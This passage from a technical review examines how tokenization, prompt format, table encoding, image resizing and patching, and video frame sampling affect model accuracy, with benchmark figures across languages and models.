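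Some of the sensitivity reported in this literature comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates that differed in wording as well as layout. Under a common scoring method, which compares the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma-2-9B's scores on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether the written answers were right, the standard deviation was about half a point. Human markers largely agreed with that model's judgments.

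The human grading also shows that steady averages can hide changes in individual answers. The graders checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) examines prompts that ask for the answer in a fixed format. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst of five formats was 76 points for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 2 points for Qwen-2.5-72B. When the prompt asked for JSON, a standard data format, Phi-4 began 85% of its answers with the characters that open a code block. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of its answers. The test also limited each answer to 24 tokens, which left little room for anything else. This failure is serious if another program has to read the output, but it is weak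 evidence about whether the model understood the question.

### Long documents and tables

Newer models cope well with different layouts in texts of moderate length. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) wrote the same facts about thousands of invented star systems, guilds and creatures as Markdown, plain lines, prose and tables. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models then answered questions about them. Up to about 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the questions correctly in every layout.

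Differences appeared in longer documents. In the 128,000-token test, Haiku answered 38% correctly from plain lines and 82% to 87% from the other layouts. The plain version had the fewest tokens, so length does not explain the failure. At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 did best with plain lines, at 87%, and scored 67% with both Markdown and prose. Three-quarters of its wrong answers from Markdown were statements that it did not have enough information. Haiku's drop is much too large to dismiss, but differences of a few points are not meaningful because each score comes from 20 questions asked three times.

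The number of instructions mattered more than their layout. With 80 rules to follow at once, almost no response in any layout obeyed them all. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash had particular trouble with some layouts. At 80 rules, its rate of following individual rules was 11 points lower when the rules were written as prose than when they were written as plain lines, and 15 points lower when they were in tables.

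Models usually receive tables as text, such as comma-separated values (CSV), Markdown or HTML, and some of these formats cannot record everything in a table. The choice of format makes little difference for simple look-ups. *LTEM* (2026) reports average accuracy of 80.8% with CSV and 81.3% with its own extended form of Markdown, and similar accuracy with HTML. But *TableEval* (2025) found that three models were about twice as good at detecting merged cells in HTML as in Markdown. Standard Markdown cannot record how many rows and columns a cell covers, as HTML does, so converting a table to Markdown can remove the information the model needs to answer.

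HTML was also the best format for most models in *TeleTables* (2026), a benchmark of tables from telecommunications standards. Llama models did slightly better with Markdown, which used 42% fewer tokens. For a table without merged cells, that saving may matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

### Whether stronger models are less sensitive

Stronger models are usually less sensitive to encoding on tasks that are easy for them, but there are many exceptions. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the more accurate models were less affected by random splits. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the test in 27 languages with some newer models. Gemma-3-12B was the most accurate with normal tokens and lost 10% of its score with random splits, compared with 11% for Qwen3-8B and 24% for Llama-3.1-8B. But when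 the text was split into single characters, Gemma lost 21% and Qwen lost 16%.

Increasing a model's size alone does little to prevent these failures. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with Llama 3.2's tokenizer, and the models lost 26%, 26% and 22% of their accuracy on altered questions. Su and colleagues found that changing the separator between examples moved Llama-3.1-70B's score on a common-sense test by 40 points and the 8B model's by 29. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for the older Llama-2-70B-chat.

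The same layout may also affect a newer model differently. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (2024) tested OpenAI's models on MMLU. GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% with prompts in JSON and 50.0% with Markdown, while a version of GPT-4 scored 77.8% with JSON and 81.3% with Markdown. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, but JSON had gone from the best format to the worst, so anyone who had chosen it for GPT-3.5 would have had to test again after upgrading.

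How close a task is to a model's limit may matter more than the model's general strength. Eliav found no differences between layouts until the documents became very long for the model. The counting results are similar. With 30 letters in the row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would usually give the right answer with either commas or section signs, so a tester would see no problem. With 100 letters, it would usually be right with commas and wrong with section signs.

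## Languages and scripts split into many tokens

A tokenizer breaks English words into small pieces mainly when they are rare, misspelled or oddly styled. In Amharic, the most widely used language of Ethiopia, it may do this to almost every word. People who write in such languages pay more, wait longer and can fit less text into a conversation. It is harder to tell whether the splitting also makes models less accurate, because these languages usually have little training text as well.

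### Why English gets the shortest encoding

If most of a tokenizer's training text is English, most of its BPE merges build English words, and it splits text in other languages into shorter pieces.

Much of the extra length can come from the tokenizer alone, as it does in Swedish. Silfverström (2026), in *The Nordic token tax*, sent 3,000 English sentences and their translations to current models and counted the tokens each provider billed. The Swedish translations had almost exactly as many characters as the originals, but the leading models used 32% to 68% more tokens for them. Viking, an open model from 2024 with a vocabulary built for Nordic languages, used only about 5% more.

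Languages with their own scripts start at a disadvantage because most tokenizers begin with bytes. UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, uses one byte for an unaccented English letter but three for a Chinese character or a letter in Ethiopic, the script used for Amharic. The Amharic greeting ሰላም ("selam") has three letters, so it takes nine bytes. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* explains that characters rare in the training text remain sequences of single-byte tokens. A tokenizer with no merges for Ethiopic would split this greeting into nine tokens, none of which stands for a whole letter.

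The nine tokens still decode to the same greeting, so no information is lost. Some tokenizers without single-byte entries do lose information, because they replace any character outside their vocabulary with one "unknown" token. This makes the token count misleadingly low, and *Inherited Weights* (Camara, 2026) corrected for it when comparing 31 languages.

Some languages would still need more tokens than others even if every language had an equal share of the training text. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each on a single language. Even with the same amount of text, the same vocabulary size and comparable content, some languages needed many more tokens than others. The gap narrowed when the researchers chose a suitable vocabulary size for each language or let merges cross the spaces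 between words, but larger vocabularies alone did not close it.

Token counts would still differ between languages if every token were a single byte. Arnett and colleagues cite measurements in which the same content takes 3.51 times as many bytes in Burmese as in English, and 3.94 times as many in Shan, another language of Myanmar.

### Measuring the ratio

The fairest comparison uses translations of the same text. If N(L, T) is the number of tokens that tokenizer T produces for the version in language L, the ratio is

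R(L, T) = N(L, T) / N(English, T).

If a sentence takes 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam and 78 in Amharic, the ratio to English is 2 for Malayalam and 6 for Amharic. Another tokenizer may give quite different ratios for the same sentence.

Silfverström's measurements from November 2026 include these:

| Model | Swedish | Danish | Finnish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.75 |
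| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.34 | 1.42 | 1.61 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.56 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 1.69 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.68 | 1.73 | 2.00 |

Claude had the lowest ratio for Swedish but needed more tokens for Finnish than Gemini, GPT or Mistral did. Although Mistral is a European company, its model needed more tokens for Swedish and Danish than the American models did. Mistral's vocabulary has about 50% more entries with French letters such as "é" than OpenAI's, but about the same number with "å", "ä" or "ö".

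The gaps are much wider across the world's languages. CLEAR, a research consortium on fairness between languages in AI, compared 200 languages in 2026 and found a 17-fold difference in token use in one model, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026). Factors other than the number of speakers also mattered. Asturian, a small language of northern Spain, does not appear in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use for training. It still did fairly well because it uses Latin letters and resembles Italian and other Romance languages in the archive.

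Vocabulary from a related or neighbouring language can also reduce the number of tokens. Camara found that a tokenizer built from Portuguese text needed about 24% fewer tokens for Guarani and Quechua, two indigenous languages of South America, than the global tokenizers tested.

Many studies count tokens per word instead, which can distort comparisons between languages. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) reports that GPT-2's tokenizer produces 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English. But the paper separates words at spaces, which Japanese normally doesn't use, so a "word" could be a whole sentence. The same tokenizer produced 8.8 times as many tokens per character. That figure can also mislead, because characters in the two languages can carry different amounts of meaning.

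### Twenty African languages

*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) has the most detailed measurements for African languages, covering 20 languages and 11 tokenizers with translations of the same sentences. The ratios below are tokens per word relative to English. The Ethiopic column averages Amharic and Tigrinya. N'Ko is an alphabet for Bambara and related West African languages.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Latin script | Ethiopic script | N'Ko script | Average of 18 languages |
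| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 | 262,000 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 2.4 |
| Llama 4 | 200,000 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 8.9 | 2.5 |
| BLOOM | 251,000 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 152,000 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 200,000 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 128,000 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4 | 100,000 | 2.3 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 3.4 |

Script affects token counts more than language does here. With GPT-5's tokenizer, Bambara has a ratio of 1.98 in Latin letters and 8.92 in N'Ko. A large vocabulary helps only if it includes the script. Gemma 4's vocabulary has 110,000 more entries than Qwen 3's, but Gemma 4 needs far more tokens for N'Ko.

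Somide's ratios are not quite the ratio R for equal content. If P is the ratio of tokens per word and W is the number of words in each version, then

R = P · W(L) / W(English).

Amharic and Zulu often express in one word what takes several in English, so their translations tend to have fewer words and P overstates the difference. If an Amharic translation had 80 words for every 100 in English, GPT-5's P of 7.36 for Amharic would mean an R of about 5.9. Somide acknowledges that word counts inflate the ratios for some languages but still uses P to estimate costs. Camara also found high ratios for Amharic on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 6.8 with the newest commercial tokenizer tested and up to 10 with older ones.

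Providers charge by the token, so text that splits into more tokens costs proportionally more. Somide estimates that a GPT-5 service handling a million queries a month, with 1,000 words in each question and 1,000 in each answer, would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. Moving the Amharic service to Gemma 4 would reduce the bill to about $49,500. Gemma's better tokenizer would cut the cost by a factor of three, and its lower price per token would cut it by a further factor of nine.

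Answers also take longer, because a model generates one token at a time. By Somide's figures, a 100-word answer from GPT-5 takes about seven times as long in Amharic as in English if the model generates tokens at the same speed in both languages.

The context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, also holds less text in these languages. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 words of English, 57,000 of Yoruba or 14,000 of Amharic, though an Amharic word may carry more meaning than an English one. An investor quoted by IT之家 gives the example of an AI tutor, which needs to remember a pupil's earlier mistakes and lessons. In some languages this history soon fills the window and the teaching gets worse, a problem that a short test question would not reveal.

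Somide left Claude and Gemini out of the main comparison because their vocabularies, the lists of tokens they use, are not public. Anthropic and Google do offer services that count the tokens in a text, which is enough to calculate a ratio, as Silfverström did for both models. But without the vocabulary, outsiders cannot see how the models split a Yoruba word or which scripts have few entries.

### Whether splitting lowers accuracy

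Models often score badly in languages with high token ratios, but the two main studies of African languages differ on how close the connection is. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on AfriMMLU, a set of 9,000 multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. More tokens per word predicted lower accuracy for every model and in all five subjects.

Somide compared GPT-4o's token ratios in 15 languages with its published scores, averaged over AfriMMLU and two other tests, and found a correlation of 0.04. With so few languages, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so this result does not rule out a moderate effect.

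The choice of tests does not explain the disagreement. On AfriMMLU alone, GPT-4o averaged 59% in the seven Latin-script languages with the lowest ratios and 63% in the seven with the highest. The disagreement may come from the choice of models, since Somide examined only one.

Some pairs of languages make it doubtful that splitting is the main cause of low scores:

| Language | Tokens per word, relative to English | GPT-4o's average accuracy |
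| --- | --- | --- |
| Swahili | 1.54 | 74% |
| Wolof | 1.52 | 37% |
| Zulu | 2.26 | 63% |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 59% |

Swahili and Wolof have almost the same ratio, but their scores are 37 points apart. Somide attributes the difference to training data, since there is much more Swahili than Wolof online, and suggests that GPT-4o's training data contained a reasonable amount of Amharic from news and religious texts. This is plausible, but the study did not measure how much text in each language the model was trained on. Amharic's 59% also does not show that splitting is harmless, because GPT-4o might have scored higher with a tokenizer that suited the language.

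The evidence does not support Somide's further conclusion that developers can switch to a cheaper tokenizer without a predictable loss of accuracy. The correlation is across languages within one model, but a developer who wants another tokenizer normally has to switch models, and the new model may handle the language better or worse.

In Chiu's larger comparison of 24 tokenizers and 15 languages, the share of words that a tokenizer kept whole strongly predicted a model's score in each language on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual test of academic subjects. In the Qwen2.5 family, whose models all use the same tokenizer, languages with more whole words also improved more as model size increased. But those languages probably had more training text too, and Chiu says the evidence cannot fully separate the two influences.

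An experiment could separate the effects of scarce data and token splitting by training four models, one for each combination of two tokenizers and two amounts of Amharic text. If scarce data were the whole cause, more text would raise accuracy and the choice of tokenizer would make no difference. If splitting mattered by itself, a tokenizer that splits Amharic into fewer tokens would raise accuracy even with the same text.

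The researchers would have to decide whether "the same amount" of training data means the same number of tokens or the same amount of text. If Amharic needs six times as many tokens as English for the same content, a developer who sets aside a million tokens for each language gets only a sixth as much content in Amharic. Heavy splitting can therefore make training data scarcer, so splitting and data scarcity overlap as explanations. Training on equal amounts of text would remove this effect, but the model with the worse tokenizer would then need more computation.

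In experiments with otherwise similar models, the choice of tokenizer makes almost no difference on English tasks but a consistent difference on multilingual ones. This is the best evidence that tokenization has some effect of its own. TokSuite's 14 models also differ only in their tokenizers, but its questions were deliberately easy and tested how well models cope with altered text, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy gap between languages.

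Ghosh and Jyothi changed how text in 27 languages was split for an already trained model, which kept its training data fixed. Random splits lowered accuracy, but the loss reflects unfamiliar splits as well as longer token sequences, because the model had not trained on those splits. Ordinary Amharic text is also split into many tokens, but the model learned Amharic from those tokens.

Comparing successive models is even less conclusive. Meta cut its tokenizer's average Ethiopic ratio from 9.3 to 3.2 between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, but it also trained the newer model on ten times as many multilingual tokens. If Llama 4 is better at Amharic, either change could be the reason. Reasoning is another complication, because Lundin and colleagues found that reasoning models narrowed the accuracy gap between languages without reducing the number of tokens in the question.

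Among languages in Latin script, accuracy varies widely but token ratios vary little, so scarce training text probably explains most of the differences in accuracy. Splitting may matter more for scripts that a tokenizer breaks down almost to bytes, but too few languages written in them have test scores to tell.

### How pooled scores hide the worst languages

These problems barely show in English scores. Chiu found no measure of tokenizer quality that reliably predicted results on English benchmarks, so a developer who compares tokenizers only on English could choose one that splits Amharic into bytes and see no difference in the scores.

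Adding a few questions in other languages to a test does little to reveal a model's failures in those languages. Suppose 10 of a test's 1,000 questions are in Wolof, and a model answers 37% of those and 90% of the others correctly. Its overall score is 89.5%, only half a point lower than if it had done equally well in Wolof.

Even an average that gives every language equal weight can hide low scores in some of them. GPT-4o's mean accuracy across Somide's 15 African languages is 59.5%, close to its score in Amharic but far above its scores in Wolof (37%), Twi (42%) and Lingala (45%). If its Wolof score fell to zero, the mean would drop by only 2.5 points.

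Average token ratios have the same weakness. Gemma 4 ranks first among the 11 tokenizers, but it uses about 46% more tokens for N'Ko than Qwen 3, which ranks fourth. AfroBench, the source of Somide's accuracy scores, has no results for N'Ko, so the script with the highest token ratio cannot lower GPT-4o's average accuracy.

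## Images and video: patches, resizing and sampled frames

Preparing images and video for a model can remove details before they reach it, whereas a tokenizer that splits Amharic almost into bytes still preserves every letter. A system may shrink a picture before cutting it into patches, and it usually passes on only some of a video's frames. Details that do reach the model can still have no effect on its answer. The vision encoder, which processes the patches, may represent two different pictures almost identically, or the language model that writes the answer may fail to use a detail that the encoder has preserved.

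### Lines that fall between patches

Suppose a model cuts images into 14-pixel patches and receives a grid of coloured squares, each 28 pixels wide. The lines between the squares lie 28, 56, 84 and so on pixels from the edge. These are all multiples of 14, so every line falls between two patches, and each patch contains one colour. With 30-pixel squares, the first line lies two pixels inside the patch that runs from 28 to 42. The next four lines lie four, six, eight and ten pixels inside their patches, so many patches contain an edge between two colours.

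Hu and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy. They drew six-by-six grids, gave each cell one of eight colours at random, and asked models for the size of the grid, using 1,200 images for each cell width. Several models did worse at regular intervals, whenever

D = k · P for a whole number k,

where D is the width of a cell after any resizing and P is the patch size. A significance test made chance an unlikely explanation.

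| Model | Cell widths where accuracy dropped | Implied patch size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 and 4.5 | 28, 42, 56, 70, 84 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 32, 48, 64, 80 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 48, 64, 80 | 16 |

Anthropic's documentation gives a patch size of 28 pixels, twice what these results imply. Claude may work like the open model Qwen2.5-VL, which cuts images into 14-pixel patches and then merges each block of four into one 28-pixel unit.

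GPT-4o's accuracy showed no regular drops at first. The model appears to resize every image to 512 by 512 pixels, so the cells of a six-by-six grid that fills the image end up about 85 pixels wide, whatever their original size. The researchers then placed the grids on a larger blank canvas, which made the cell width vary again after resizing. On a canvas of 448 pixels, accuracy dropped at cell widths that were multiples of 14 pixels. On canvases of 480, 512 and 544 pixels, it dropped at multiples of 15, 16 and 17, as the formula predicts. This is good evidence that the patch borders cause the drops, because a problem with particular cell widths would not shift with canvas size.

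A simple program could rebuild the whole of an aligned grid by comparing the colours of neighbouring patches, so the lines can still be recovered, although the paper describes them as erased. The model evidently compares neighbouring patches less reliably than it detects an edge within a patch.

Few photographs contain evenly spaced lines, so the effect on ordinary pictures is probably smaller. It is also hard to measure, since moving the patch borders should help with some pictures and hurt with others. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) added white space around pictures from five benchmarks without changing the pictures. Accuracy fell by at most 10% when the space extended in both directions, but by 5% to 18% when it extended in only one, making a long strip, even though the strip contained fewer patches. Schild and de Melo suggest that models have little experience with the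 patch positions in such strips. Models also did better with the picture in the centre of the white space than in the top left corner, probably because they learned from pictures whose subject is usually in the middle.

### How much of a small object survives

When a system shrinks an image from width W to width W′, an object w pixels wide becomes

w′ = w · W′ / W

pixels wide, and it keeps a share (W′ / W)² of its pixels. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, give the example of a car 20 pixels wide in a drone photo of 8000 by 6000 pixels. Recent Claude models reduce a photo of this shape to 2212 by 1659, so the car arrives about 5.5 pixels wide. If it was also 20 pixels long, only about 31 of its 400 pixels remain, enough to fill 4% of one 28-pixel patch. Under the lower limits of older Claude models, about 10 pixels would remain.

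Vohra and Xu tested how much detail seven models need to read text. Each image showed a random five-character code on a plain grey background, circled in red so the model could find it easily. They varied the height of the letters and the size of the background. The table gives the letter height, in pixels of the original image, at which a model read half the codes correctly.

| Model | 1024 × 768 | 2048 × 1536 | 4096 × 3072 | 8000 × 6000 |
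| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default setting | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" setting | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

Claude's two resolution levels allow a direct check on whether shrinking explains the rise. On the two largest backgrounds, the higher level keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the lower one. If shrinking were the only influence, letters would have to be 1.74 times as tall at the lower level. The measured ratio was 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet on the largest background, but only about 1.55 for both on the next largest.

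A large image can evidently make small text harder to read even when every pixel reaches the model, so shrinking cannot fully explain Qwen's results. Qwen's system leaves the three smaller backgrounds at full size, but the letters had to be 9.0 pixels tall on the third and only 5.4 on the first.

Vohra and Xu then asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs. They sent each photo whole, and then as a reduced overview with four or nine overlapping tiles cut from the original. Every question included the option that the image did not show enough detail to tell, and choosing it counted as wrong.

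| Model | Whole photo | Overview and tiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6% | 65.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7% | 83.7% |

The OpenAI models scored low on whole photos mainly because the default setting rejected 215 photos as too large. On the accepted photos, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 79.0%. Users at least know something went wrong when a photo is rejected, whereas a shrunken photo produces an ordinary-looking answer.

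Models from different developers responded differently when they lost a detail. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model answered correctly with tiles but not with the whole photo. In about half of these cases, both Claude and Gemini chose the option to say they could not tell. In most of the others, Claude gave a wrong answer but rated its confidence below 70 out of 100. Confident errors made up only 5% to 9% of all these cases for Claude, compared with 43% to 48% for Gemini. On the eye test, Gemini had rarely claimed to read codes that were too small, so its results there did not predict these confident errors. Gemini may have behaved differently here because a multiple-choice question always offers a plausible guess.

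### Missing pixels or too few patches

The tiles also helped with photos that Claude had not shrunk. On the 304 questions about those photos, they raised Haiku's accuracy by 12.2 points and Sonnet's by 5.3. On the 297 questions about photos that Claude had shrunk, the gains were 16.8 and 17.2 points. Restoring lost pixels may explain why the gains were larger for the shrunk photos, but it can't explain any of the gains for the others.

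In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On V\*, a set of questions about small objects, the models scored 48% to 59% when the images had one-seventeenth as many pixels as the originals. At full resolution, the two Qwen models scored 79% to 84%. When the researchers added a close-up of the relevant area, all three models scored 91% to 95% at every resolution.

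A close-up cropped from the original file restores pixels lost in resizing and spreads the object over more patches. For example, an image of 448 by 448 pixels has 256 patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and a small object might cover nine of them. If the system crops that area and enlarges it to the size of the whole image, the object covers all 256 patches. Enlarging a crop of the shrunken image also spreads the object over more patches, but it adds no new information.

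Ge and colleagues tested this on errors that a close-up from the original had corrected. Even with images shrunk 17-fold, enlarging the blurred area corrected 47% to 73% of these errors. Enlarging a random area of equal size corrected only 1% to 3%, so the improvement did not come simply from adding a second image. When the researchers allowed any degree of enlargement, they could correct 68% to 94% of the errors without new pixels from the original.

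In most of these cases, the shrunken image still contained enough information, but in too few patches for the model to use it. In the rest, the model needed pixels that were lost in the shrinking, and this happened more often when the system had shrunk the image more. The researchers supplied the location of the object, so the results apply to cases where somebody already knows where to look. They also tested fairly small models, and larger ones may make better use of a few patches.

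### Different pictures with nearly the same embedding

The encoder's training affects which details it preserves. Many vision-language models use an encoder based on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with their captions. A caption such as "a dog on a lawn" leaves out which way the dog is facing, so the training does little to make CLIP represent that direction.

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of pictures that CLIP barely distinguishes. They compared whole-image embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and selected pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. From 150 such pairs they wrote 300 simple questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model scored on a pair only if it answered correctly for both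 pictures, so guessing would give 25%.

People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the vision-language models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing on the pairs. These models are now nearly three years old, and the researchers chose the pictures because CLIP confused them, so the scores are weak evidence of how models handle ordinary pictures or how current products perform.

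The researchers also tested larger versions of CLIP and its successors on nine kinds of visual difference. Larger models and more training data helped with only two of them, colour and the state of an object. Raising the image resolution from 224 to 336 pixels made little difference either, increasing the share of pairs that OpenAI's CLIP matched to the right descriptions from 19.3% to 20.0%. Higher resolution evidently does not help much if training never rewarded the encoder for representing the relevant difference.

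Models built on CLIP tended to fail on the same kinds of difference as CLIP itself, with correlations above 0.7. These correlations only suggest that CLIP caused the failures, because they rest on nine categories and some differences may be hard for any model. Tong and colleagues found better evidence by mixing DINOv2's output into CLIP's. The resulting model answered more questions about these differences correctly, so the original encoder was at least partly responsible for the errors.

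Two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.95 still differ by an angle of about 18 degrees, which may be enough for another program to tell them apart. Models such as LLaVA also use the output for each patch, which can contain details missing from the embedding of the whole image.

### Details that the language model does not use

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested whether useful details reach the language model. Its benchmark, BlindTest, has seven tasks a young child could do, such as counting overlapping circles or naming the letter inside a red ring. Four leading models of 2024 averaged 58%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%.

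Low resolution is an unlikely cause, because most results barely changed with the size of the image. More space between the shapes did help, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting circles from 66% to 100%. Some errors came instead from a pattern's similarity to a familiar image. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a pattern of more than five circles, it answered "5" 99.7% of the time, presumably because the pattern resembled the five Olympic rings.

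The researchers then trained simple linear classifiers on the encoder outputs of two small open models. These classifiers did almost perfectly on two tasks that the models themselves often failed.

| Task | Guessing | Classifiers | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do two circles touch or overlap? | 50% | 99.8% and 100% | 73% and 84% |
| How many times do two lines cross? | 33% | 99.5% and 100% | 33% and 38% |

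The encoders had therefore preserved the information. As with the probes in the counting studies, this does not mean that the language models could easily have used it, because the classifiers were trained on thousands of labelled pictures made by the same program as the test pictures. That training seems to have been important, since a classifier for circles trained only on widely separated or heavily overlapping pairs did poorly on pairs that almost touched.

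Reasoning did not help the models of that time. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 72.8% on BlindTest without reasoning and 71.6% with it. Writing about a picture does not give the language model more visual detail, whereas spelling out a word does expose its letters.

Newer models do much better on at least some tests of this kind. On the three groups of tasks in *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 35% and 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 66% and 84%. The tasks differ from those in BlindTest, so these figures do not show how much models have improved on the original problem.

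In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) asked three open models whether an object was in a picture, then applied each model's output layer to its middle layers to see which answer it would have given at that point. In 68% to 91% of the errors, at least one middle layer favoured the correct answer. Replacing the model's internal state at these layers with its state for another picture almost never corrected the final answer, so Zhang concluded that the correct answer was present but had no influence.

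Neither part of this conclusion is secure. The middle layers favoured the correct answer in 95% to 100% of the errors where that answer was "yes", and in under 5% of those where it was "no". Layers that favoured "yes" for every picture would produce the same result without encoding anything about the object. The replacement test is also weak, because when a model wrongly answered "no", the replacement came from a picture for which "no" was correct, so there was little reason to expect it to change the answer to "yes".

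*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides better evidence by changing the picture and keeping the question the same. One pair shows an ostrich with two legs and an edited version with three. Across 197 pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones, where it usually gave the familiar number instead.

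Classifiers trained on the model's middle layers often recovered the true count. When the model wrongly gave the familiar number, a middle-layer classifier assigned the true count a probability above 50% in about half of cases for the 3-billion-parameter version and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The researchers also copied the smaller model's internal state for an edited picture into its processing of the normal one. Copying at late layers moved the answer towards the edited count, while copying at early layers had almost no effect. The information was present earlier but affected the answer only near the end, where the model often produced the familiar number instead.

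Further training also raised the smaller model's accuracy, from 11.6% to 65.2% on the examples the researchers analysed. Replacing only the language model's layers with their retrained versions was enough to produce this gain, so the encoder must have supplied useful information from the start. However, the model may also have learned that the familiar number is usually wrong in this test.

The route from picture to answer also depends on the question. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-4B usually names an object by reading the image patches directly. To say whether one object is left or right of another, it first transfers the visual information to the tokens of the question. When the researchers blocked the direct route, the model switched to the other one and still answered correctly. Blocking part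 of a model can therefore make that part look unimportant even if the model normally relies on it.

### Events between video frames

Most systems treat a video as a series of still images taken at regular intervals. If an event lasts d seconds and the system takes r frames per second, the chance that at least one frame shows the event is

p = min(1, d · r),

provided that the event starts at a random moment. At one frame per second, an event of 0.3 seconds has a 30% chance of appearing. The other 70% of the time, the model receives nothing that shows it.

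Counting brief events is even harder. If a gate opens three times for 0.3 seconds each, at unrelated moments, the chance of catching all three at one frame per second is 0.3³, or 2.7%. At five frames per second, each opening will appear in at least one frame. But half the time it will appear in only one, which may not show whether the gate is opening or closing.

Many systems also limit the total number of frames. With a limit of 64, the frames of a three-minute video are about 2.8 seconds apart, and the chance of catching a 0.3-second event drops to 11%. Video frames may also reach the model in less detail than photographs, as they usually do with Gemini. The model can therefore miss a small object that appears only briefly, either because it falls between sampled frames or because the frame shows too little detail.

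*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 1,000 questions about brief events, such as a ball changing direction or a button flashing on a screen. The researchers timed a sample of the events, and 88% lasted a second or less. People answered 84% of a sample of the questions correctly, while the best model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 39.6%. The scoring was strict, because a multiple-choice answer counted only if the model chose it in every order of the options.

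The researchers then gave four models more frames per second.

| Model | 1 frame | 5 frames | 8 frames | 16 frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.3% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 36.2% | 37.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.1% | 24.8% | 25.3% | 25.7% |

Increasing the sampling rate from one frame per second to five raised the Gemini models' scores by about 10 points, which suggests that sparse sampling had caused some of their errors. On counting questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 19.7% to 30.1%. The Qwen models gained much less, and none of the four models gained much from rates above five frames per second.

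Missing frames do not explain most of the remaining errors. For 300 of the questions, two people examined the frames that the open models received at eight frames per second. They judged that the frames contained enough evidence to answer at least 278 of the questions, yet the models scored only 21% to 32% on those. Removing the frames that showed the event cut the accuracy of another model, Qwen3.6-27B, from 30.7% to 15.7%, so that model did make some use of the evidence.

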